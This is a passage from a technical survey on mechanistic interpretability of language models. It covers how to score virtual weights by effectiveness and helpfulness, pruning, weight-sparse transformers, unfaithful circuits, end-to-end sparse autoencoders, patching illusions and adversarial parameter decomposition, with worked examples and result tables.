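Turner and colleagues call this Fisher effectiveness, because the weighted variance comes from the Fisher information. A large weight can have a low score if its source is rarely active, or if the model already gives token j a probability near 0 or 1 whenever the source is active. For example, if a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness on that input is 0.000002. A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 50,000 times as much.

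For helpfulness, recall that the model exponentiates the logits and divides by their total to get probabilities. Removing the weight multiplies token j's part of the total by e<sup>−su</sup>, so the whole total changes by a factor of 1 − P<sub>j</sub>(1 − e<sup>−su</sup>). The loss is the logarithm of the total minus the logit of the correct token. Its average rise is therefore

$$\text{helpfulness}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\!\big(1-P_j(1-e^{-su})\big)+su\,c_j\Big],$$

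where c<sub>j</sub> is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

For example, let su = 2 and P<sub>j</sub> = ½. Removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 nats if j is the correct token and lowers it by 0.57 nats otherwise, so the weight helps on average if j is correct in more than 28% of such cases. Most weights likewise help on some tokens and hurt on others, and it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. The researchers estimated effectiveness for every weight on 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation for weights that end inside the model, so across the whole model they measured it only for samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

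### A large weight that only does harm

The training text includes some paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, by predicting "E" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and its position scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the neurons score "ATION" highest. "E" ranks first overall because it is the only token that scores fairly high on all three paths.

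The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training set. The second term of the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero and the first always negative, so on this data the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that the weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capitals.

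This is stronger evidence of interference than the central cluster of logit weights that Bricken and colleagues found for their Arabic feature. Turner and colleagues measured the effect of this one weight, and because it connects two tokens, it cannot result from errors in a learned set of features. Its cause is less certain. They attribute it to superposition because nothing in the data would make it large if training could set each virtual weight separately. This is plausible for 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions, but they did not train a model with separate weights for comparison. The loss was also still falling when they stopped training, so a longer run might have removed some harmful weights.

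### How far size is a guide

For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are also helpful. They raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and of tokens that encode the first part of a Chinese character. The strongest negative weights lower the scores of tokens in the Latin alphabet, such as " European". Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

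Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain near the top, among the helpful ones. Effectiveness measures only how much a weight changes the output, so it cannot filter out a weight that regularly makes predictions worse.

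A weight's size can also be a poor guide to its importance when weights act together. One feature is active on line breaks within repeated declarations in program code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention. The two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount, so the feature depends little on where a token stands. The line-break token itself has only a small positive weight, while other whitespace tokens have the most negative weights. Both kinds of token receive similar input from the surrounding code through attention, and the negative weights keep the feature off for whitespace that is not a line break. These negative weights and the line-break weight rank highest by effectiveness.

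### Removing most of the weights

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the top one was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful weight. This makes sense because training puts much more pressure on weights that often change the output than on weights that rarely do.

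The researchers then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had not used to compute the scores:

| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens would give 8.32, so the weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats. Removing the 85% of weights ranked least effective undoes only 1.4% of this reduction. Removing the smallest weights first is far worse at every level. Even with the effectiveness ranking, performance is much worse when only 1% of the weights remain, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

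### Nearly half the weights help a little

On the tokens and features tested, the model uses a large share of its connections, although the pruning results might suggest that it uses only a small set. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights and found that 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect at all, and about 40% had a negative average. Keeping every helpful weight would leave roughly 158 million connections to interpret in a one-layer model. Some of the positive averages are probably noise, since a weight with no real effect on the loss would come out positive about half the time. But when the researchers counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, tens of percent remained.

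These results are compatible with the pruning results because most of the weights counted as helpful have tiny effects, and pruning mostly removes weights with tiny effects. In the sample, the most helpful 2.43% of weights accounted for 90% of the summed positive helpfulness. On average, these weights were about 170 times as helpful as the other helpful weights. Helpful and harmful weights were almost equally common, but the helpful effects added up to about 13 times as much as the harmful ones.

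How sparse the model seems therefore depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. Keeping 2.43% of the weights would leave about 8 million, almost three times the number of parameters in the original model, and would lose a tenth of the summed helpfulness. If the effects added up, the loss would rise by about 0.5 nats, enough to lower the typical probability of the correct token by almost 40%. Keeping 99% of the summed helpfulness takes 13.6% of the weights, close to the 15% that remained in the last pruning test.

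### The limits of removing one weight at a time

The effects of removing individual weights do not always add up. If two weights duplicate each other, each may seem useless when researchers remove it alone, although removing both would do damage. Weights that cancel each other, like the two position inputs to the line-break feature, may instead seem important when removed alone, although removing both would change little. The pruning test partly avoids this problem because it removes millions of weights together, but the estimates of summed helpfulness do not.

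The number of helpful weights also depends on which units the weights connect. Suppose that 100 tokens that end words each raise the scores of the same 100 tokens that begin words. Connecting the tokens directly takes 10,000 weights, all of them helpful. With one feature for "end of a word" and another for "start of a word", it takes 201 weights, with 100 into the first feature, one between the two features, and 100 out of the second. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would make the model much sparser, but that a better score for the existing weights would not. Their transcoder has several polysemantic features, and the attention heads are probably polysemantic too. But nobody has found units in which this model is sparse, so many of the small helpful weights may reflect real complexity.

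### Connections that never come into use

Researchers at Anthropic had already found signs of interference in larger models in 2025. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer research model, they examined a feature that leads the model to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

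They then took 1,000 features involved in addition problems and checked about 150 million tokens to see whether the two features joined by each connection were ever active together. For many of the smaller weights, fewer than a tenth of the pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Turner and colleagues describe this as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, but the conclusion in the original analysis is about the 18-layer model.

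A connection that goes unused in a sample isn't necessarily interference. Rare, unrelated features are seldom active together, so many connections are likely to go unused, but the sample could also miss a rare case in which a connection is useful. Negative weights are harder to judge because a strong negative weight can be the reason two features are never active together.

To filter out unused connections, the researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. For a weight U<sub>ij</sub> from feature j to feature i, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

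$$\text{ERA}_{ij}=U_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f_j\,\mathbf 1(f_i>0)\big],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 when feature i is active and 0 otherwise. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so a second version gives more weight to inputs on which feature i is strongly active:

$$\text{TWERA}_{ij}=U_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_if_j]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i]} .$$

If feature activations are either 0 or 1, TWERA is the virtual weight times the fraction of inputs activating feature i that also activate feature j. A weight of 5 between features that are never active together gives a TWERA of 0, while a weight of 0.1 gives 0.05 if feature j is active on half the inputs that activate feature i.

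The game feature's strongest connections made much more sense when ranked by TWERA. They still included a similar game-naming feature and one for ultimate frisbee, while many unrelated features dropped out. But TWERA also gave high scores to some extremely small virtual weights, so the ranking partly reflects which features occur together rather than how strongly the model connects them. Both scores also miss inhibition, because a weight that always keeps its target switched off scores zero. Fisher effectiveness avoids this for weights that end at features by recalculating the feature's value without the weight. Otherwise, Turner and colleagues found it quite similar to the earlier scores.

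Olah and colleagues tested such scores in their toy network, where they could compare each score with the weight's true effect on the loss. The scores were much better at finding the weights that account for most of the loss than at finding every real weight. This fits the results from the one-layer transformer, where scores that take little compute find the most important connections but do not cleanly separate the many weak ones.

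Another approach is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. To study two-digit addition, the researchers kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feed into features for sums that end in 5.

These weights connect the transcoder's features, so they describe the language model only if the transcoder works the same way, which it may not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps, cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step connections. The output is still correct, but the intermediate steps are missing.

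### Training with sparse weights

Researchers can train a model that has few connections instead of searching a dense model for the ones that matter. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They began with dense weight matrices. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

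One way to find out what a model uses for a particular task is to search for the smallest circuit that still does the task well enough. The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream, and its connections are the non-zero weights between them. The search removes nodes by fixing their activations at their average value. Over 20 simple tasks, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

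One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

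Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because it tests the explanation on inputs that the researchers did not use to find the circuit.

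*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a comment on this research by one of its authors, describes sparse weights as a straightforward way to guarantee that there are no interference weights. If one treats neurons and residual dimensions as the features, almost all pairs have a connection of exactly zero. Some of the remaining connections may still be unhelpful or hard to understand. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts, especially in more complex tasks, were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally advantageous.

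Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so researchers cannot use sparse training to build competitive models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with learned maps to and from the activations of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

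### Small circuits that do something else

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But some circuits did not work the way the complete model did.

The clearest case concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for the circuit search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed with a shortcut, choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The complete model, which Drori describes as 3,072 dimensions wide, was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on this shortcut.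 Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original examples. Many of these circuits used the shortcut and failed when the names had the same gender.

There were other signs of the same problem:

- The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes.
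- In the complete model, one attention head focused on the name in the sentence. In the circuit, it attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining nodes were almost silent except on names.
- One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the complete model.

These failures are possible because the search selects circuits only for being small and giving correct answers. Removing most of a network changes the inputs to the remaining nodes, and those nodes need not keep their original roles. A researcher commenting on Drori's post proposed a stricter test, in which a faithful circuit should still work whichever of the supposedly irrelevant nodes an adversary chooses to remove.

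Drori concludes that the search is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. The results also don't fully apply to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set removed activations to zero instead of their average. This gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages might have given more faithful ones. The criticism applies less directly to the pruning of the one-layer transformer, where Turner and colleagues scored each weight in the complete model instead of searching for a combination that gave the right answers.

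In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one non-zero weight at a time from an otherwise complete model, without searching for a circuit, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 210". They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. A rule counts as good if restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of its effect on the loss in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens.

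They tested the sparse Python model from OpenAI, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's work, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text:

| Model | Weights with a good rule on the original text | On one new sample of text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
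| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models grows as the test becomes stricter. The difference also appears among weights with similar effects on the loss, so it isn't only because sparse models have more influential weights. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the most influential weights passed the strictest test, but most non-zero weights failed it. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight contributes. The dense models' low scores are for their stored weights, which connect polysemantic neurons, so these scores don't show that the virtual weights between well-chosen features would be equally hard to interpret.

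## Why a readable or active feature may not be used

Many connections between features do nothing on a typical input, and many of the features that appear in a layer's activations may not affect the output either. Similarly, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, because of superposition, the activations interact with more small pieces of a network's weights than matter to the output.

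For features, the claim is that local activations overstate the causally used features. Three premises support it:

1. A simple reading of the activations contains interference, so absent features can look active.
2. A decoder can read properties that the network never learned to compute.
3. Activations carry structure from the data that later layers may ignore.

### Readable, active and used

A feature is readable if a decoder can recover its value from the layer, active if its value on the current input is not zero, and used if the network's later computation depends on it.

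The two-neuron layer from the discussion of ablation shows that a feature can be active and readable without being used. Its features have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) and the values 3 and 1, so h = (1.8, 2.6). Suppose the rest of the network computes only 0.8h<sub>1</sub> + 0.6h<sub>2</sub>, which gives 3. The second feature is active, and a decoder reads it exactly, since −0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 1. But ablating it changes h to (2.4, 1.8), and the output is still 3.

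A network can also use a feature that no decoder can read. If red, green and blue are all active at 1 in the plane, their directions cancel, so no decoder can detect red from h. Ablating red still moves h from (0, 0) to (−1, 0), which can change the output.

A model's output can depend on a feature being inactive. Suppose a later layer predicts a singular verb unless a feature for plural subjects is active. With a singular subject, ablating that feature changes nothing because its value is already zero. A researcher has to set it to a nonzero value to find the dependence. The choice of which output to measure also matters, because a feature that doesn't affect the next token may still affect later ones through attention.

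### False detections from interference

Suppose 10,000 features have random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and 20 of them are active with the value 1. A researcher reads each feature by taking the inner product of h with its direction. For an absent feature, the reading is the sum of 20 random overlaps, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1/1,000. Its standard deviation is therefore √(20/1,000), or about 0.14. The number of mistakes depends on the threshold above which the researcher calls a feature active:

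| Threshold | Absent features reported as active | Active features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | About 380 | Almost none |
| 0.5 | About 2 | 0.003 on average |
| 0.6 | 0.1 on average | 0.04 on average |

At a threshold of 0.25, about 95% of the features counted as active are absent. Raising the threshold removes almost all of these false positives, but only because every active feature has the same high value. If ten features have the value 1 and ten have the value 0.25, a threshold of 0.25 picks up about half of the weak ones, along with about 76 absent features. More active features also add noise. With 50 features active at the value 1, even a threshold of 0.5 gives about 126 false positives.

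These are errors in reading, so they don't show whether the network uses its active features. A sparse autoencoder can avoid many of them because it learns its reading vectors and thresholds from data. But the network's next layer also takes inner products with h, so it receives similar noise unless its weights and biases suppress it.

### Combinations that a random layer makes readable

Even an accurate reading may be weak evidence of what the network learned. In a simple construction, a random layer like those of Hänni and colleagues makes ANDs readable without any training.

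Let each neuron read every on-off feature with a random weight of +1 or −1, and give it a ReLU and no bias. To read "A and B", multiply each neuron's activation by its weight for A and its weight for B, average over all N neurons, and double the result:

$$\text{reading}=\frac2N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_{jA}\,s_{jB}\,h_j .$$

Here s<sub>jA</sub> and s<sub>jB</sub> are neuron j's weights for the two features. If only A is active, a neuron's activation doesn't depend on its weight for B, which is equally often +1 and −1, so the terms cancel on average. If A and B are both active, only the neurons with a weight of +1 for both features fire. They make up a quarter of the layer and each has an activation of 2, so the average is ½ and the reading is 1.

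With 1,000 neurons and two active features, the reading for any pair except the active one has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A threshold of ½ is about eight standard deviations above zero, so this layer makes nearly all 499,500 ANDs of 1,000 features readable. More active features weaken the signal and add noise. With four active, the reading for a true pair averages only ½, and reliable detection requires a wider layer.

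No part of this layer is dedicated to a particular AND, and there is no later layer to use one. A probe that reads "French and about dogs" from a trained network could therefore have found a by-product of random mixing. Comparing the probe with one trained on a randomly initialized copy of the network would help rule this out. Autoencoders need the same control, since Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders produce interpretable features even from random transformers. But a feature that arose by accident may still be used, because training can teach a later layer to read an AND that was already there.

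### Features of the activations and features of the model

More generally, the features of a layer's activations may differ from the features of the model. The first best describe the statistical patterns in that layer, while the second give the simplest description of the model's own computation. A method that studies each layer in isolation may find the features of the activations and miss those of the model.

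Suppose a network computes a function of two coordinates, x and y, and all its data lie on a complicated curve. The network treats x and y as independent and does not use the curve. An autoencoder could still learn hundreds of directions, each active on a short segment of the curve. People might find these features easy to describe, yet no step of the computation would use them. Language data contain far more regularities than a finite network can learn to exploit. Activations are functions of the data, so they are likely to retain many regularities that the network does not use.

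An autoencoder may also combine features that later layers use separately, such as "red" and "square". The sparsity penalty can favor a single feature for "red square" because the penalty depends only on the feature values, not on what later layers use.

Computing a function can create structure that later layers do not use. For example, ten ReLU neurons might jointly approximate x², and the next layer might use only one weighted sum of their activations. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space then affects the output, and the nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products of the calculation.

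The pair of neurons that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is an even smaller example. An autoencoder would probably find one feature for positive x and one for negative x, because the two neurons are never active together. The next layer doesn't distinguish between these features, so changing the activations from (2, 0) to (0, 2) leaves the output at 2. Ablating the feature for positive x, however, changes the output from 2 to 0. The ablation shows that the output depends on this feature, but it doesn't show that the network treats positive and negative x differently.

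In these small cases, a researcher can find the relevant direction from the next layer's weights. This becomes much harder if, say, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. The groups of neurons must then overlap, and the next layer reads many directions at once.

### How much follows from this argument

The examples show that studying layers in isolation can fail, but critics doubt that it necessarily does. One objection is that a different breakdown of the same information can still be useful. If a later feature depends on redness, both "red square" and "red circle" will connect to it, so a researcher can work out their common role. The choice of breakdown may hardly matter to someone who only wants to know which concepts a network represents.

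Defenders of the argument reply that the same could be said of individual neurons. Neuron activations describe a layer exactly, and every feature direction is a combination of neurons. If researchers have to study later layers to find out which combinations matter, the activations alone are not enough. This reply is convincing if the goal is to understand how the network computes its output, but less so if the goal is a readable list of concepts, since neurons do not provide one.

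Researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This can reveal that a feature has no effect. But changing a direction that is merely close to one the network uses would also affect the output, and researchers often don't know exactly what change to expect.

None of these examples measures how much of a real language model's activations goes unused. One way to measure this is to compare an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output with one trained to preserve its activations.

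### Autoencoders trained on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, made this comparison in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Their end-to-end autoencoder has the same architecture as a standard one but a different loss. During training, its output replaces the layer's activations, the frozen language model runs its remaining layers, and the loss measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones:

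$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\sum_i\hat f_i .$$

Here y and ŷ are the probabilities before and after the replacement, and the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. Using active features to represent structure that doesn't affect the output would increase the penalty without reducing the first term, so training discourages it.

Such an autoencoder could reach the right output by sending unusual activations through the later layers, so the researchers trained a third type, whose loss also penalizes differences between the later layers' activations and their original values. The table compares autoencoders that raise the language model's loss by similar amounts. The original loss is 3.139, and the increases are in parentheses.

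| Layer | Active features, standard | Active features, end-to-end | Active features, end-to-end with later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

The standard autoencoder needed at least roughly twice as many active features per token as the other two types to perform similarly. At layer 6, it also needed more features overall, about 26,000 compared with 22,000 and 15,000 for the others. Using a larger autoencoder or twice as much training data did not noticeably improve the standard method. The standard autoencoder also faithfully reproduced a direction in the activations that had little effect on the output, while the third type did not.

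These results support the claim that an ordinary list of active features includes many that matter little to the output, but they don't show that the model ignores half of the list. An end-to-end autoencoder may merge several useful features into one direction, or find a shorter description that the model does not use. There is evidence of the second problem, because activations from the plain end-to-end version differed greatly from the originals in later layers, and training with another random seed gave quite different features. The third type mostly avoided these differences in activations and between seeds, and still used far fewer features than the standard method, so its figures are better evidence.

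Automated descriptions were at least as accurate for the third type's features as for the standard features. A feature that people can describe well therefore does not necessarily matter more to the model.

### Small circuits for one behavior

One can test which features of an existing autoencoder affect a particular behavior without training a new one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using standard autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M. In one task, the model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers".

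To measure a feature's effect, they ran the model on the singular sentence but gave the feature the value it has in the plural one. This is activation patching. With m for the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", the feature's indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE}=m(\text{singular input, feature value from the plural input})-m(\text{singular input}).$$

A separate run for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients and kept the features with the largest ones. They then set everything outside this circuit to its average value. If m<sub>C</sub> is the average score with only the circuit intact, m<sub>0</sub> the score with everything averaged, and m<sub>full</sub> the score of the complete model, the circuit's faithfulness is

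$$\frac{m_C-m_0}{m_{full}-m_0} .$$

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Removing a few of the circuit's nodes from the complete model destroyed its ability to do the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. So only a small part of what the autoencoders can represent matters for this choice of verb.

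This finding is limited because the patching test compares two nearly identical sentences. A feature with the same value in both has no measured effect, even if the model needs it to predict a verb at all. The model may also use features outside the circuit for other predictions. A circuit small enough to study by hand, with 86 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The circuits also include error nodes, which represent the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct (1–15% of the variance). Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance, so the model relies on information that is missing from the autoencoders' features. A list of active features can therefore include features with little effect and omit information that the model needs.

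### Features that do affect the output

Marks and colleagues also showed that some autoencoder features have the effects their descriptions suggest. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender instead of profession. On a balanced set, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time.

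The circuit behind the classifier had 67 features. The researchers inspected them without using any balanced labels, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, and ablated them:

| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After ablation and further training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
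| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Agreement of 50% with gender is chance level, so the classifier had been using features the researchers could recognize as gender-related. This is strong evidence against the idea that readable features are generally unused, although it concerns a classifier built on the language model, not the model's own predictions.

Steering, which means adding to a feature's value and observing the output, gives similar evidence. When Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers. This shows that later layers respond to these features when they are very strong. But amplification can push a feature far beyond its normal range, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature at ordinary values.

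### When interventions mislead

Features can duplicate each other, so ablating them one at a time may miss features that the network uses. Suppose a later layer computes min(1, a + b), and features a and b both have the value 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Patching only the part of the activations that lies along one direction can lead to the opposite mistake, where the patch changes the output even though the network doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the output but is zero on every normal input. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for plural subjects and (−1, 0) for singular ones, and the difference between them doesn't affect the output.

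Suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a plural input into a singular one. The two activation vectors differ by (2, 0), and the projection of this difference onto the direction is (1, 1). The patched vector is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), which changes the output. The output changes because the patch uses a difference in the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, to activate the second coordinate, which was dormant. This result can be mistaken for evidence that the layer passes on the subject's number along this direction.

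Copying the whole activation vector would reveal the mistake in this example, because the result is (1, 0), which has no effect. The check is less clear in a real network, where copying the whole vector also changes other features that matter.

An effect along a mixed direction can also be genuine. If the network represents plural subjects as (1, 1) and singular ones as (−1, −1), the same patch turns one normal vector into the other. Later layers still ignore the first dimension, but the second now varies with the subject's number on normal inputs. Nearly every direction has some part that the next layer ignores, so finding such a part does not show that the effect is an illusion. The researcher has to check whether the part that later layers read varies with the feature without intervention.

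### Decomposing the weights instead

Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a network's weights that each input requires, without first dividing the activations into features. An early form of it was the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that led to the 50-neuron network. Bushnaq and colleagues applied a newer version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a remainder that training keeps small:

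$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} .$$

Subcomponent c takes the inner product of the incoming activations with v<sub>c</sub> and outputs u<sub>c</sub> scaled by the result. The method can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can in principle separate computations that overlap in superposition.

A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g<sub>c</sub> between 0 and 1. Training then tests these estimates in three steps:

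1. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between g<sub>c</sub> and 1. An importance of 1 keeps the whole subcomponent, and an importance of 0 allows its partial or complete removal.
2. Choose these numbers at random in some tests. In others, let an adversary search for the combination that changes the output most.
3. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance estimates so that the output changes as little as possible, while a penalty keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

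This is stricter than removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together, because the output should also stay the same when only some of them are removed, or are removed only partly. If two subcomponents duplicate each other, they cannot both count as unimportant, since one test might remove both. If two cancel each other out, both count as important, because removing only one would change the output.

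The method distinguishes how active a subcomponent is from whether the network uses it. A subcomponent's local activation is its inner product with the incoming activations, scaled by the length of u<sub>c</sub>. One subcomponent responds mainly to verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 12.7 on "do" and 19.1 on the first "like", and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0.

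For this measure, the claim that activity exceeds use is almost true by definition, because an inner product is rarely exactly zero and so nearly every subcomponent interacts with nearly every input to some degree. The claim is more informative for autoencoder features, whose thresholds already remove weak readings. The best evidence for it in that case is the comparison with end-to-end autoencoders.

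The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 of those used, or 2.1%, were important at a given token. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached this higher loss after 11.8% of its training computation, so the 205 subcomponents leave out a good deal of what it learned.

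One advantage of the decomposition over autoencoders is that the number of subcomponents depends less on the researcher's choices. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in the main run, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a somewhat different count. With transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. The decomposition also needed fewer active parts than ordinary transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the same objectives.

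To test their understanding, the researchers edited one subcomponent that is active at the start of emoticons, such as after a colon. They replaced its writing direction with one that promotes the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and the researchers had chosen an easy case. Still, the edit had the effect expected from the subcomponent's description.

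### Six subcomponents or 150

The number of subcomponents a prediction seems to need depends heavily on the test. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction in two ways.

The simpler search keeps a few subcomponents, removes all the others, and checks whether the model still predicts "her". Six subcomponents were enough, and they form two easily understood paths. One carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects the verb and promotes pronouns. The second search kept 150 subcomponents. It also requires the prediction to survive when an adversary fully or partly restores any of the removed subcomponents.

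| Test | Probability of "her" with 6 subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| All others removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others restored at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others restored by an adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Both circuits predict with higher confidence than the complete model in the first two tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the small circuit leaves out parts of the model that raise the probability of other words. The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but the probability the complete model assigns to it also depends on the omitted parts.

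A task with angle brackets shows that the simpler search can be wrong about what the model uses. After "< u , v", the complete model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing a group of attention subcomponents in layer 1 lowers this to 0.015, so the model depends on them. But in a circuit already pruned of all the subcomponents judged unimportant, removing the same group leaves the probability close to 1. An ablation inside a pruned circuit can therefore make an important part look unused. Drori's small circuits for pronouns had a similar weakness, since they gave correct answers without working the way the complete model did.

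The adversarial test has its own problem, because small effects can add up. Suppose each of 9,800 subcomponents changes a token's score by 0.01, with about half raising it and the rest lowering it. Removing each with a probability of one half typically changes the score by about 0.5, but an adversary who removes only those that raise it can lower it by about 49. A drop that large can completely change the output, even though each subcomponent seems irrelevant alone and random tests rarely reveal the combined effect.

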